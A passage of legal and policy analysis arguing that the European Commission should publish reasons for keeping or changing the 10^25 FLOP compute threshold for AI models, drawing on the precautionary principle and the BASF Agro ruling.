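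Precaution justifies acting on incomplete evidence partly because institutions will review their decisions when better evidence arrives, so the case for requiring the Commission to justify its threshold gets stronger with time. The Commission's outside experts recommended a higher figure in 2025, and the number of models above the threshold has grown several times over, but the Commission has published no reasoned decision to keep it at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission may have good reasons, such as the speed at which algorithms improve, but a court could reasonably ask to see them.

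The Commission would also need reasons to change the figure. It would do so by delegated act, which is its own measure, so *BASF Agro* suggests that it should first compare the effects of moving the threshold with those of leaving it. For that, it would need to know how many models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, how they perform on tests of dangerous abilities, and what the stricter duties cost their providers. The AI Office can now demand much of that information.
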